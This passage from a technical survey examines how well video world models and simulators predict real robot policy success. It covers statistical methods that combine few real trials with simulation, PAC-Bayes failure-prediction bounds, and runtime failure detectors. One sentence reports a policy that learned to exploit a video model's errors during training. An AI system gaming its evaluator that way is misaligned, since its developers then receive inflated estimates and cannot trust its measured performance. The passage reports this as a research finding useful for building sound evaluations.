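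A model's predictions can correlate highly with actual success and still lead to a poor choice of policy. The comparison model in the same test, another video generator adapted to LIBERO, had a correlation of 0.91. It underrated the three strongest policies, which succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its predictions were therefore 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, so the best policy had the lowest prediction of the three.

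*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used a physics simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, for the true results and replayed recorded actions as Tu and colleagues did. Its 240 episodes covered 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, with ten episodes each. Half the settings gave the table and objects unfamiliar textures. An earlier video model, Ctrl-World, had an average gap of 12.9 points and was too optimistic by 5.4 points overall. DreamTrue reduced these figures to 7.1 and 0.4. Its overall optimism was so low because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

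| Study | Source of the true success rates | What the model received during an episode | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Real robot | Actions chosen from generated frames | 0.88 | Not given |
| Tu and colleagues | Real robots | Recorded actions | 0.98 | 2.4 points |
| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | Actions chosen from generated frames | 0.99 | 2.8 points |
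| Li and colleagues, DreamTrue | RoboTwin 2.0 simulator | Recorded actions | 0.96 | 7.1 points |

A video model's close agreement with a physics simulator is useful evidence about a real robot only if the simulator is accurate. In *SO-101 Bench*, which concerns a small, inexpensive robot arm, an ordinary physics simulator overestimated real success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the policy. Errors that vary this much between policies can reverse their ranking, and a video model that matched the simulator perfectly would reproduce the wrong ranking. For example, a policy that really succeeds 50% of the time would appear to succeed 81% of the time if its error were 31 points, while a policy that really succeeds 70% of the time would appear to succeed only 79% of the time if its error were 9 points.

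### How one model can err in both directions

A simulator makes two kinds of error about an episode's outcome: it can show a success where the robot would fail, or a failure where the robot would succeed. Let s be the real success rate, a the share of real failures that appear as successes, and b the share of real successes that appear as failures. Then

predicted success rate = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

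and the prediction is too high by a(1 − s) − bs. A weak policy gives the simulator many failures to get wrong, which pushes the prediction up, and a strong policy gives it many successes to get wrong, which pushes the prediction down.

In the RoboTwin test, Ctrl-World showed 26 of 144 real failures as successes (18%) and 13 of 96 real successes as failures (14%). If these error rates held for every policy, it would predict a 25% success rate for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time, 45% for one that succeeds 40% of the time, and 80% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. It would overestimate real success rates below 57% and underestimate those above. A report that a simulator overestimates success by 5 points is therefore incomplete without the real success rates of the policies tested.

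The formula also fits the model that underrated strong policies in the LIBERO test. That model predicted 15% to 22% fewer successes than those policies achieved. A simulator that often shows successes as failures will produce this pattern, and the gap between predicted and actual success will grow as developers improve their policies.

### Why failed grasps turn into successes

Much of video models' tendency to overpredict success comes from their training data. Demonstrations recorded for robots are mostly successes, so they rarely show a gripper closing on nothing. When a policy misses an object, the model may generate a video in which the object rises with the gripper anyway. Yin and colleagues found that such "hallucinated success" was the most common error of models trained on human-collected data.

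They dealt with this by letting a robot play. One AI model proposed tasks from the camera image, often in unusual wording, and a policy attempted them for up to eight hours without supervision. The 30 hours of data contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps. For missed grasps, a model trained on this data produced frames closer to the real ones than a model trained on six hours of human demonstrations did. Robot play also worked better than the same amount of play by a human operator, so the benefit did not come only from the quantity of data.

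Li and colleagues collected no new robot data. They altered the end of recorded movements so that the robot might miss, generated videos of the result, and had people label visible faults, such as an object rising without support. They then trained a second model to detect these faults and used its scores as a reward for training DreamTrue. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%. The method can correct only visible faults, so a plausible video may still show a cup staying in the gripper when the real one would slip.

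Written instructions can make a video model's predictions even more optimistic. Tu and colleagues found that when a model receives a description of the task, the video may follow the description instead of the robot's actions. Given "put the cup on the shelf", for example, the model may show the cup ending up there because it does in many of the training videos. They therefore gave HF-WM the same neutral sentence for every robot episode. In tests of six other models, the movements in the generated videos matched the robot's actions less well for failed episodes than for successful ones.

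### Why successes turn into failures

A video model can also cause an attempt to fail when it would have succeeded in reality. Small objects may disappear, duplicate or change shape when a gripper touches them, and if a grape disappears, the robot cannot put it in a box. In one of the Veo videos, a new object appeared while the robot was handling another. The policy chooses its next action from the generated frames, so a distorted image may also lead it to make a mistake it would not make with a real camera.

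These errors accumulate. In the *GigaWorld-1* tests (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each full episode had about 20 to 30 video segments, each continuing from the one before. If each segment had a 2% chance of losing the object, an episode of 25 segments would lose it about 40% of the time, and a policy that never fails on a real robot would have a predicted success rate of about 60%. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 such segments from seven video models, with matching runs on real robots. They concluded that, for evaluating policies, following the robot's actions faithfully over a long episode matters more than producing realistic images over a short one.

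Davies and colleagues measured the decline in episodes lasting 61 to 105 seconds. In an early version of PrimeSim, the match between generated and true frames fell by 18.3 decibels from the start of an episode to the end. Training on whole episodes and giving the model a memory of the initial scene and selected later moments reduced the fall to 6.0 decibels. The images improved greatly, but these figures do not measure how many outcomes became correct.

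Short episodes avoid some of this decline but can end before the policy finishes its task. A policy that needs ten seconds to fold a towel will fail every eight-second test. If its real trials allow enough time to finish, the prediction will be too low even with perfect video. Short episodes and lost objects could both contribute to the low predictions in the Veo study, but the published results don't separate the possible causes.

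### The judge is part of the predictor

In the Veo and DreamTrue tests, people judged whether each video showed a success. GPT-5 did this for HF-WM, and a small image classifier did it for PrimeSim. A strict judge may count a distorted video as a failure because the object's final position is unclear, while a lenient one may accept an object that only seems to be in the right place.

The PrimeSim test counted an episode as a success if the classifier detected success in any frame, so even rare false detections could inflate the success rate. If the classifier wrongly detected success in one frame out of 1,000, independently across frames, a failed 200-frame episode would have an 18% chance of counting as a success. Mistakes in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real effect would probably be smaller. The close match with LIBERO suggests that false detections were rare or that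 missed successes offset them. A change in lighting or background could change how often either error occurs, because the classifier was trained on LIBERO images.

Raters for Ma and colleagues scored each video from 0 to 3. A video scored 2 or 3 if its outcome matched the real one and 0 or 1 if it did not, with the higher score in each pair for better image quality and more faithful movement. These scores are useful to someone developing a video model, but the average can rise because the images improve while the outcomes stay the same. The average also doesn't show whether the wrong outcomes were optimistic or pessimistic. Predicting success rates requires the two error shares, a and b, separately.

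### The right success rate with the wrong failures

A simulator can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still misrepresent its weaknesses. Suppose a policy fails in half its real episodes, dropping the object in 40% of episodes and reaching for the wrong one in 10%. If the simulator predicts 20% for drops and 30% for wrong objects, its success rate is right, but a developer who relied on it would spend most of their effort on object choice when the main problem is the grip.

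*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in seven video models by comparing them with two physics simulators and a real humanoid robot. It divided failures into planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. In the example above, each type's frequency is off by 20 points. On RoboTwin, the average error ranged from 15.9 points for the best model to 33.5 for the worst.

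The models were also poor at predicting the stage of a task at which each policy tends to fail. Correlations across policies were weak for all seven models, including the one that best tracked success rates. PlayWorld's results are more encouraging. Its predicted mix of failures broadly resembled the real one for several policies, but Yin and colleagues show this only for a few representative cases.

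WorldFailBench tests more directly whether video models can forecast the effect of changed conditions. Zhang and colleagues searched in simulation for pairs of similar scenes in which a small change in an object's position, orientation or size lowered a policy's success rate, then checked whether the video models reproduced the drop. On RoboTwin, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. For example, if moving a basket reduces the actual success rate from 80% to 30%, a model might predict a fall from 75% to 65%.

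The test uses only pairs chosen for a known drop, so it cannot measure how often a model predicts a drop that does not occur. But it does show that a model can predict success rates well and rank policies correctly in familiar scenes, yet miss the point at which a policy stops working. This is a serious weakness because people who test a robot under changed conditions are usually trying to find that point.

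### Would a correction line hold for new policies and conditions?

The obvious remedy for a biased simulator is to fit a line between predicted and real success rates and use it to correct later predictions. For the 24 combinations in the RoboTwin test, Li and colleagues fitted

Ctrl-World's prediction = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087

so one would subtract 0.087 from a new prediction and divide by 0.919. A prediction of 50% would become 45%.

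If the two error shares were the same everywhere, such a line would hold for any policy, and its slope would be 1 − a − b. With Ctrl-World's overall shares, the slope would be 0.68 and the intercept 0.18. The fitted slope is much closer to 1, which suggests that the error shares varied between the combinations. The fitted line therefore describes this mix of policies and tasks, and another mix could need a different line.

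The shares can vary between policies because a video model may turn a near miss into a success more readily than an attempt to grasp the wrong object. Two policies that fail equally often can therefore receive different predictions. Yin and colleagues saw large errors in their comparison models when policies interacted with objects in ways that were rare in the training data. In *SO-101 Bench*, subtracting 20 points from every prediction would still leave errors of up to 11 points. Correcting the predictions with any rising line would also leave the strongest policies in the LIBERO test in the same wrong order.

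Training a policy inside a simulator is a harsh test of whether the simulator's accuracy carries over to new policies, because the training rewards any behaviour that the simulator wrongly shows as a success. Davies and colleagues trained one policy in PrimeSim, and its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim estimated 60.1% before training and 71.9% after, so it stayed accurate through this amount of training. When Yin and colleagues tried something similar with a video model trained on human demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors and its real success rate fell. An evaluator that is accurate for ordinary policies may therefore be inaccurate for policies optimized against it.

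New conditions are a greater risk than new policies. Suppose a video model underestimates every policy's success rate by 5 percentage points in ordinary scenes, so a developer adds 5 points to each prediction. In the moved-basket example, this would raise the prediction from 65% to 70% when the real rate is 30%. The correction would make the forecast worse because the model already overestimates success in that scene. The developer could find this error by running real trials in the new condition, but not by running more in the old one.

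One could use the data from the Veo study to test directly whether a correction fitted in ordinary scenes still works under shifts. This would mean fitting a line relating predicted to real success rates for the eight policies in ordinary scenes, using it to predict real success rates for the five policies under each of the four shifts, and comparing those 20 predictions with the real trials. The published correlations can't answer this question, because each covers only one policy or one kind of shift, and the size of the bias could differ between them. If the corrected predictions were off by no more than trial noise, there would be some basis for quoting them under similar shifts.

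## Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A correction fitted in ordinary scenes may fail in new ones, but a developer who can run some real trials in the new conditions can measure the simulator's bias there. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get an interval for a policy's average real performance. The interval is valid no matter how biased the simulator is, though a poor simulator makes it wider.

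### Prediction-powered inference

Their method, SureSim, is an application of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. The developer draws a large number of scenes at random from the conditions of interest and simulates the policy in all of them. The real robot then attempts a small random selection of the same scenes, which gives a real and a simulated score for each of these *paired* scenes. The estimate is

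average simulated score over many scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 paired scenes, it succeeds 41 times in simulation (82%) and 32 times in reality (64%). The simulator overestimates the success rate by 18 percentage points on these scenes, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 18 = 62%.

The real trials alone give 64%. The estimate is 2 points lower because the paired scenes were 2 points easier than average in simulation. The simulator only adjusts for luck in the choice of real scenes. Its bias cancels between the two terms, as in PERRY, the method for logged episodes.

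### Correlation matters more than bias

Let Y be the real score in a scene and F the simulated one. With n paired scenes and N other simulated scenes, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N

where

Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2ρ · SD(Y) · SD(F)

and ρ is the correlation between paired scores. Real trials alone have a variance of Var(Y)/n. Even with unlimited simulation, the simulator therefore helps only if ρ is greater than SD(F)/(2 SD(Y)), which is about 0.40 in the example.

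The example's totals are compatible with very different correlations. In the best case, the simulator wrongly shows a success in nine scenes and makes no other errors. In a worse case, it wrongly shows a success in 15 scenes and a failure in six. The bias is 18 points in both cases, but the usual large-sample formula gives different 95% intervals:

| | Correlation | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
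| Nine errors, all optimistic | 0.62 | 62% ± 11 points |
| 15 optimistic errors, six pessimistic | about 0 | 62% ± 17 points |
| Real trials alone | none needed | 64% ± 13 points |

In the second case, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator. More simulation would hardly help in either case, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 pairs. In the first case, infinitely many simulated scenes would narrow the interval only from ±10.9 to ±10.6 points.

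A remedy is to give the simulator less weight when its scores correlate poorly with real ones. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) proposes estimating the best weight from the data, and calls the result "essentially never worse" than using real data alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be worse when real data are scarce, because the same few trials are used to estimate both the weight and the agent's performance. For normally distributed scores, the weighted estimate is better than n real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for 10 trials and 0.13 for 60.

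Below that threshold the loss is small. Even with no correlation, the variance is about 14% higher with 10 trials and 2% higher with 60. Using the same trials to set both the weight and the interval is a more serious problem, because it tends to make the interval too narrow. SureSim avoids this by always giving the simulator full weight, but it can then do worse than real trials alone.

### Sixty paired evaluations

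Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka Panda robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them down elsewhere. They used about 120 real objects and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph for the physics simulator ManiSkill3. For the additional simulations, they took up to 2,100 other objects from an existing collection.

The evaluation covered two policies. The first, a diffusion policy, had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The second, π0, is a general-purpose robot model that was trained further on seven objects, with 40 demonstrations of each. Both policies received partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp, so the results are average scores, not success rates.

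A single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, because small differences in position can change the outcome. For each real starting position, the researchers therefore averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a 2 cm square. They repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of 60 paired evaluations from their data. For the diffusion policy, each evaluation was an object's average score across five starting positions, so 60 evaluations represent 300 robot runs.

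| | Diffusion policy | π0, four positions | π0, three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, paired scenes | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation of paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real evaluations saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

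For the diffusion policy, SureSim's 90% interval was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Real trials alone would need about 80 evaluations to match it. The variances suggest a larger saving is possible, since one (0.054) is about half the other (0.104). Part of the shortfall probably comes from how SureSim computes intervals. It assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for differences from −1 to 1, twice the range.

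In the last column, the simulator saved no real trials even though its average was only 5 points too low, about the same error as for the diffusion policy. π0 almost always succeeded from these three positions, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. Adding a fourth, harder position raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.59 with the same policy and simulator. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of scenes as well as on the simulator, and a developer cannot assume that a value measured on one mix will hold for another. The result also makes the method less promising for verifying a very reliable policy, since nearly all of its real scores will be alike.

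### Does the interval cover the true average?

The real robot's true average score is unknown, so the researchers treated one simulated lighting setup as reality and another as the simulation, and used 400 held-out scenes to establish the "true" average. They also generated artificial scores with a known average. SureSim's intervals reached the intended coverage in the artificial tests, while a rival method's coverage fell short in some settings as the amount of simulated data grew. With only 100 repetitions per setting, a shortfall of a few percentage points could go undetected. The stronger evidence for SureSim's coverage is a mathematical proof, which holds for any number of trials if the scenes are independent draws from one distribution.

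The experiment may not have met that condition, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. The researchers removed types of object that had no real counterpart and found that the two sets of simulated scores looked similar. But for π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the others, so SureSim would lower its estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78. That adjustment is correct if the real objects happened to be easy ones, but if the other collection is simply harder, it is an error that the guarantee doesn't cover.

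### Real trials without a simulator

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use only real trials in the changed conditions. They tested a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink and was trained with no other objects on the table. It succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts with another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were all other colours. At 95% confidence, the success rates are at least 3.5% and 64.1%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy in the second setting, but one who needs 90% could not accept it in either.

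The standard lower bound is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance. Since successes come in whole numbers, this bound is usually a little too cautious. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the coverage exactly 95% and the bound as tight as possible. But the same result can then give different bounds, which range from about 0.028 to 0.040 for 4 successes in 50 trials.

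The researchers also checked coverage in simulation by changing the colours in five tasks. For each task, they computed 100 lower bounds on the success rate, each from 40 runs. Between 90% and 97% of the bounds were below the success rate measured over 1,000 runs, reasonably close to the intended 95%. The colour changes greatly reduced success in two tasks and did little harm in the other three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

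A simulator that saved 25% of real trials would reduce 50 pours to about 37. To get a similar saving, Badithela and colleagues had to scan the background, calibrate the cameras, adjust the lighting and model every object. For a single policy in one or two settings, running the extra 13 trials may well be easier than building the simulator. A simulator makes more sense when a developer can reuse it for many policies or when each real trial is expensive.

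### When to stop and what to test next

The bounds from real trials hold only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good will overstate the success rate. Sequential methods correct for this, so testers can check the results after every trial and stop once they have enough evidence. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that sequential testing reduced the number of trials needed to compare two policies by 25% to 35%.

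*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies. A simulator or video model helps decide which policies to test next, but only real results count as evidence, so a bad simulator cannot invalidate the ranking. In one test, a video model whose predictions had almost no correlation with real performance (0.05) did little harm. A good one, with a correlation of 0.89, reduced the number of real trials only from 204 to 195. The method's larger reductions, up to 50% compared with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, come mainly from the statistics rather than the simulator.

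*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a collection of imperfect simulators to weight real trials. Before each trial, an algorithm makes an imaginary bet on whether the result will be above or below the current average, and larger bets give the trial more weight. If the simulators provided no useful information, the algorithm's imaginary wealth would have at most a 5% chance of ending at 20 times its starting value. Growing wealth therefore suggests that the simulators are informative, but it does not provide a confidence interval for the robot's performance.

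Testers can also choose the conditions of each real trial. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, fit a model that predicts a policy's score from object position, table height and camera view, then run the trial expected to be most informative. To test this method, they ran 2,331 real trials across three tasks and replayed them in different orders. With a budget of 100 trials, choosing trials this way typically matched the best accuracy of random choice with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

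The model also predicted scores accurately at a table height and camera view that were absent from the policy's training. But the model itself could learn from trials in those conditions, and the new height was midway between two familiar ones, so the study doesn't show that such a model can forecast performance at an untried table height. SureSim cannot yet be combined with active selection of real scenes, because it needs them to be selected at random.

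### What happens under a new kind of shift

SureSim's guarantee covers average performance over the distribution the developer drew the real scenes from. If those scenes had tables between 70 and 80 cm high, the interval applies to the average over that range and not to an 85 cm table. Vincent and colleagues state the same limit for their bounds. To get a valid interval at 85 cm, the developer must either run new real trials at that height or assume that the simulator's bias is the same there.

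The π0 results give a reason to doubt that assumption. If the four starting positions were equally common, the averages imply a real score of about 0.35 at the fourth position and a simulated score of about 0.48. The simulator therefore overestimated the score by about 13 points there, but underestimated it by 5 points at the other three. A developer who used the bias at the first three positions to correct the simulated score at the fourth would have predicted 0.53, which is 18 points too high, and more simulation would not have revealed the error.

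A developer could test the assumption by running paired trials in both the old and new conditions and comparing the average difference between simulated and real results. Even with the better agreement in the earlier example, the developer would need about 230 pairs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in bias. The real trials in the new condition would then be enough to estimate the new success rate within about 6 points without a simulator.

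The test is more useful if it covers many kinds of change, because its results can then inform forecasts for untried conditions. A developer could measure the bias in ten changed conditions, predict the real success rate in each using the average bias from the other nine, and check how often the intervals contain the result. Differences in bias beyond trial noise would show how much wider the intervals need to be. If the bias varied between conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% interval for an eleventh, similar condition would need to be at least ±20 points, however many scenes the developer simulated.

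## Failure predictors trained on many environments

Paired trials in ten changed conditions give only a rough idea of how a simulator's bias varies. When environments are easy to generate, a developer can instead run the policy in thousands of them and train a predictor on the outcomes. Farid, Snyder and colleagues did this for a drone and a robot arm in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022). They also proved an upper limit on how often such a predictor will be wrong in new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments.

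### One result per environment

Each environment is a field of obstacles or a set of mugs on a table. The predictor needs no access to the policy's inner workings. At each step it takes the latest camera images and outputs "success" or "failure", and "failure" counts as an alarm.

If the policy fails, the run counts as a true alarm if the predictor raised at least one alarm before the failure, and as a miss otherwise. If the policy succeeds, the run counts as a false alarm if the predictor raised an alarm at any step, and as correct otherwise. The predictor's error rate is the share of all runs that are misses or false alarms.

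Successive images from one run are closely related, so they can't serve as independent data. Farid and colleagues therefore score each run as a single prediction, either right or wrong. Ten thousand independently sampled environments then give ten thousand independent results, so a standard theorem about classifiers applies.

### The bound

The theorem belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It concerns a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single one. The developer chooses a distribution P before seeing the training environments and a distribution Q afterwards, then draws a neural network from Q to make predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

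error in new environments ≤ error in training environments + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far training has moved Q away from P. A large value means the predictor may have fitted quirks of the training environments, so the margin grows. With 10,000 environments and δ at 1%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points if Q equals P and 5.5 points if the KL term is 50. Farid and colleagues trained P on a separate set of environments to keep this term small.

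The drone chose among recorded manoeuvres to avoid obstacles. In one setting the obstacles were placed at random, and in the other some were initially hidden from the drone behind others. The arm had to lift one of three mugs without hitting it hard, using policies from three stages of training. Each drone predictor learned from 20,000 simulated environments and each arm predictor from 10,000, with half of each set reserved for P.

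| Task | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on predictor's error | Error in simulation | Error on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 in 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 in 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 in 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 in 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 in 30 |

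In simulation, the bounds were 2.4 to 2.9 points above the observed error, which is close for a guarantee of this kind. A predictor that never raised an alarm would have an error rate equal to the policy's failure rate, and the trained predictors had at most half that error rate in every row.

The trials on real robots are too few to test the bounds. If the drone predictor's true error among random obstacles were 20%, well above its bound, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing at most one error in 15 trials. Similarly, the middle arm policy's 4 errors in 30 trials (13.3%) are no real evidence against a bound of 13.0%. The drone predictors missed none of the 11 real failures, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 24%.

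### Misses need their own bound

A predictor can have a low error rate and still be useless. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which the policy fails 12.5% of the time, partly for reasons that the sensors can't detect. The predictor with the lowest possible error rate never raises an alarm, so it is wrong only 12.5% of the time but misses every failure. More data would not change this.

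They therefore derive separate bounds on the share of failures missed and the share of successes that trigger an alarm. Training can give more weight to either type of error. In simulation, the observed rates closely followed these bounds as the weights varied.

These bounds are much looser when failures are rare. The bound on misses includes the earlier margin divided by a cautious estimate of the policy's failure rate. A margin of 2.2 points becomes about 9 points if a quarter of runs fail, but 220 points if 1% fail, which makes the bound worthless. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate may require very many training environments.

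### Where the proof needs the same distribution

The proof first considers a predictor that the developer chooses before seeing the data. Its average error over N independently sampled environments is an unbiased estimate of its expected error in a new one, and the two are rarely far apart when N is large. The KL term then accounts for the developer actually choosing the predictor after seeing the data.

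If the new environments come from a different distribution, the average error in the training environments is no longer an unbiased estimate of the error in new ones. As N grows, it converges to the error rate under the training distribution. The argument behind the KL term still holds because it concerns the choice of predictor, not the environments. The bound therefore remains valid for the error rate under the training distribution, and more training environments tighten it, but they don't make it a bound on the error in the new environments.

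Adding the *total variation distance* between the training and new distributions makes the bound valid for the new environments. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any set of environments. If 20% of the drone's new environments contain a kind of obstacle absent from training and the rest are as before, the error could be as high as 0.8 × 12.8% + 20%, or about 30%. For an arm trained at tables 70 to 80 cm high and moved to one of 85 cm, the distributions don't overlap, so the added term is 100 percentage points and the bound is uninformative. Farid and colleagues leave bounds for shifted environments to future work.

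Even moving from simulation to a real robot is a distribution shift. The paper suggests differences between simulated and real camera images as one possible reason for the middle arm policy's result.

### Failures too rare to learn from

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Learning to predict falls from this agent alone would have required far more episodes than training it did, so the researchers trained the predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. The predictor estimated the probability of a fall from the starting pose and the stage of training.

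The method samples many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. It was compared with testing random starting conditions, for five humanoid agents and five agents driving a simulated car.

| | Random testing, median runs to a failure | With the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
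| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails. The method selects starts in proportion to √f, where f is the predicted probability of failure from a given start, and weights each observed failure by 1/√f to correct for the uneven selection. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the estimate, because the factor cancels. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is badly calibrated, provided f is above zero wherever the agent can fail. For driving, the method needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% reliability. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

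The savings depend on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues say that their approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. Suppose half of an agent's failures begin from starts where f is 10,000 times too low relative to the rest. The method selects those starts a hundred times less often than it should, so a modest test will probably include only failures from the other half and estimate the failure rate at about half its true value. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because an occasional test will include one of the neglected failures and give it a very large weight.

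An agent's failures during training can be a poor guide to where the final agent will fail. A simpler method in the same study reran the final agent from every start that had caused a failure in training. For one of the humanoid agents, this found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others.

Uesato and colleagues' method offers some protection against the problem. Their humanoid predictor gives a higher probability of failure for starting conditions unlike those in its training data, and a developer can also run random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. But all their tests draw starting conditions from the agent's training distribution, so the results apply to a new agent under familiar conditions.

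### Disagreement among five agents

An agent may also have only a few training environments. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained five agents independently on the same 10 levels of a simplified version of CoinRun, a game in which the player runs towards a coin and must not fall into lava. They repeated this with 25, 50 and 200 levels. Each agent estimates its own future reward, and the warning score combines the mean μ of the five estimates with their standard deviation σ:

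U = αμ + βσ

where α and β are weights, and σ is a measure of ignorance of the kind that Young criticizes.

In tests on 1,000 unseen levels, including the disagreement in the score improved warnings of a fall at the next step for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for agents trained on more levels. It also helped less with falls within ten steps, which were much harder to predict in general.

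This limits the practical value of the warnings. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps into lava lands a few steps later and can't be saved in mid-air, so a warning one step before the fall may come too late for the human intervention that Kenton and colleagues have in mind. The score also only separates dangerous moments from safe ones. Like the robot hand's score, it would need to be converted into a probability before anyone could check its calibration.

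In a simpler game on a 5 × 5 grid, the failure predictor was a classifier that learned from past deaths which moves led into lava. It blocked any move with too high a predicted risk, which reduced deaths in unseen grids. But with more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than agents without it, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

### Learning from successes alone

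Developers of real robots often have no recorded failures, because causing them can damage the robot or its surroundings. Many recent detectors therefore learn only what successful runs look like. These detectors work only while the robot is acting, so they can't give a forecast before a run starts.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. One score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network with fixed random weights processes the policy's embedding of each image, and a second network is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first network's output. The score is the second network's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar images.

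The other score measures how uncertain the policy is. FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy, sorts them into small regions of space and calculates the entropy, which is high when the samples are scattered over many regions. Variance would be misleading because it is also high when the samples are split between two good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The entropy stays fairly low in that case because the samples fall into only two clusters.

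FIPER adds up each score over a recent stretch of the run and compares the sum with a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They tested FIPER on runs that included changes such as blocks of a different size, a rotated rope or a chair in a new starting position.

| Task | Test runs | Share with a shift | Failures detected | False alarms among successes |
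|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 75% | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 50% | 98% | 56% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 20 | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 100% | 7% |

The rates for the simulated tasks combine familiar and shifted runs, which could hide a large difference between the two. In the sorting task, for example, the overall false alarm rate of 43% could combine a rate of 10% in familiar runs with 60% in shifted ones. The real tasks had only shifted runs, but too few to estimate the rates precisely.

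*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports the two conditions separately for a simulated task in which two robots close a box. The policy succeeded 91% of the time with familiar boxes and 41% of the time with boxes of other sizes. The policy plans several steps ahead and plans again before finishing them, so successive plans overlap. Agia's detector, STAC, adds up the differences between the overlapping parts over the run. All the detectors below used the 95th percentile of scores from 50 successful runs as their threshold, which should give about 5% false alarms.

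| Detector | Failures detected, familiar | False alarms, familiar | Failures detected, shifted | False alarms, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Smallest difference between sampled plans | 100% | 3% | 100% | 73% |
| Distance in the policy's embeddings | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance in embeddings from CLIP, a general image model | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

All four had few false alarms with familiar boxes, so a test in familiar conditions would not have shown which of them would fail when the box size changed. The embedding detectors raised an alarm in every run with the new box size, including all the successful ones, so they were detecting the change in size rather than the failures.

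STAC did less well on some tasks in the tests of FIPER, detecting 9% of failures in block sorting and 35% in block stacking. The comparison is not entirely fair to STAC, because the researchers added up its scores over a short window instead of the whole run. They argue that whole-run totals detect failures largely because failed runs last longer, so the warnings come late.

### What ten or fifty successful runs can guarantee

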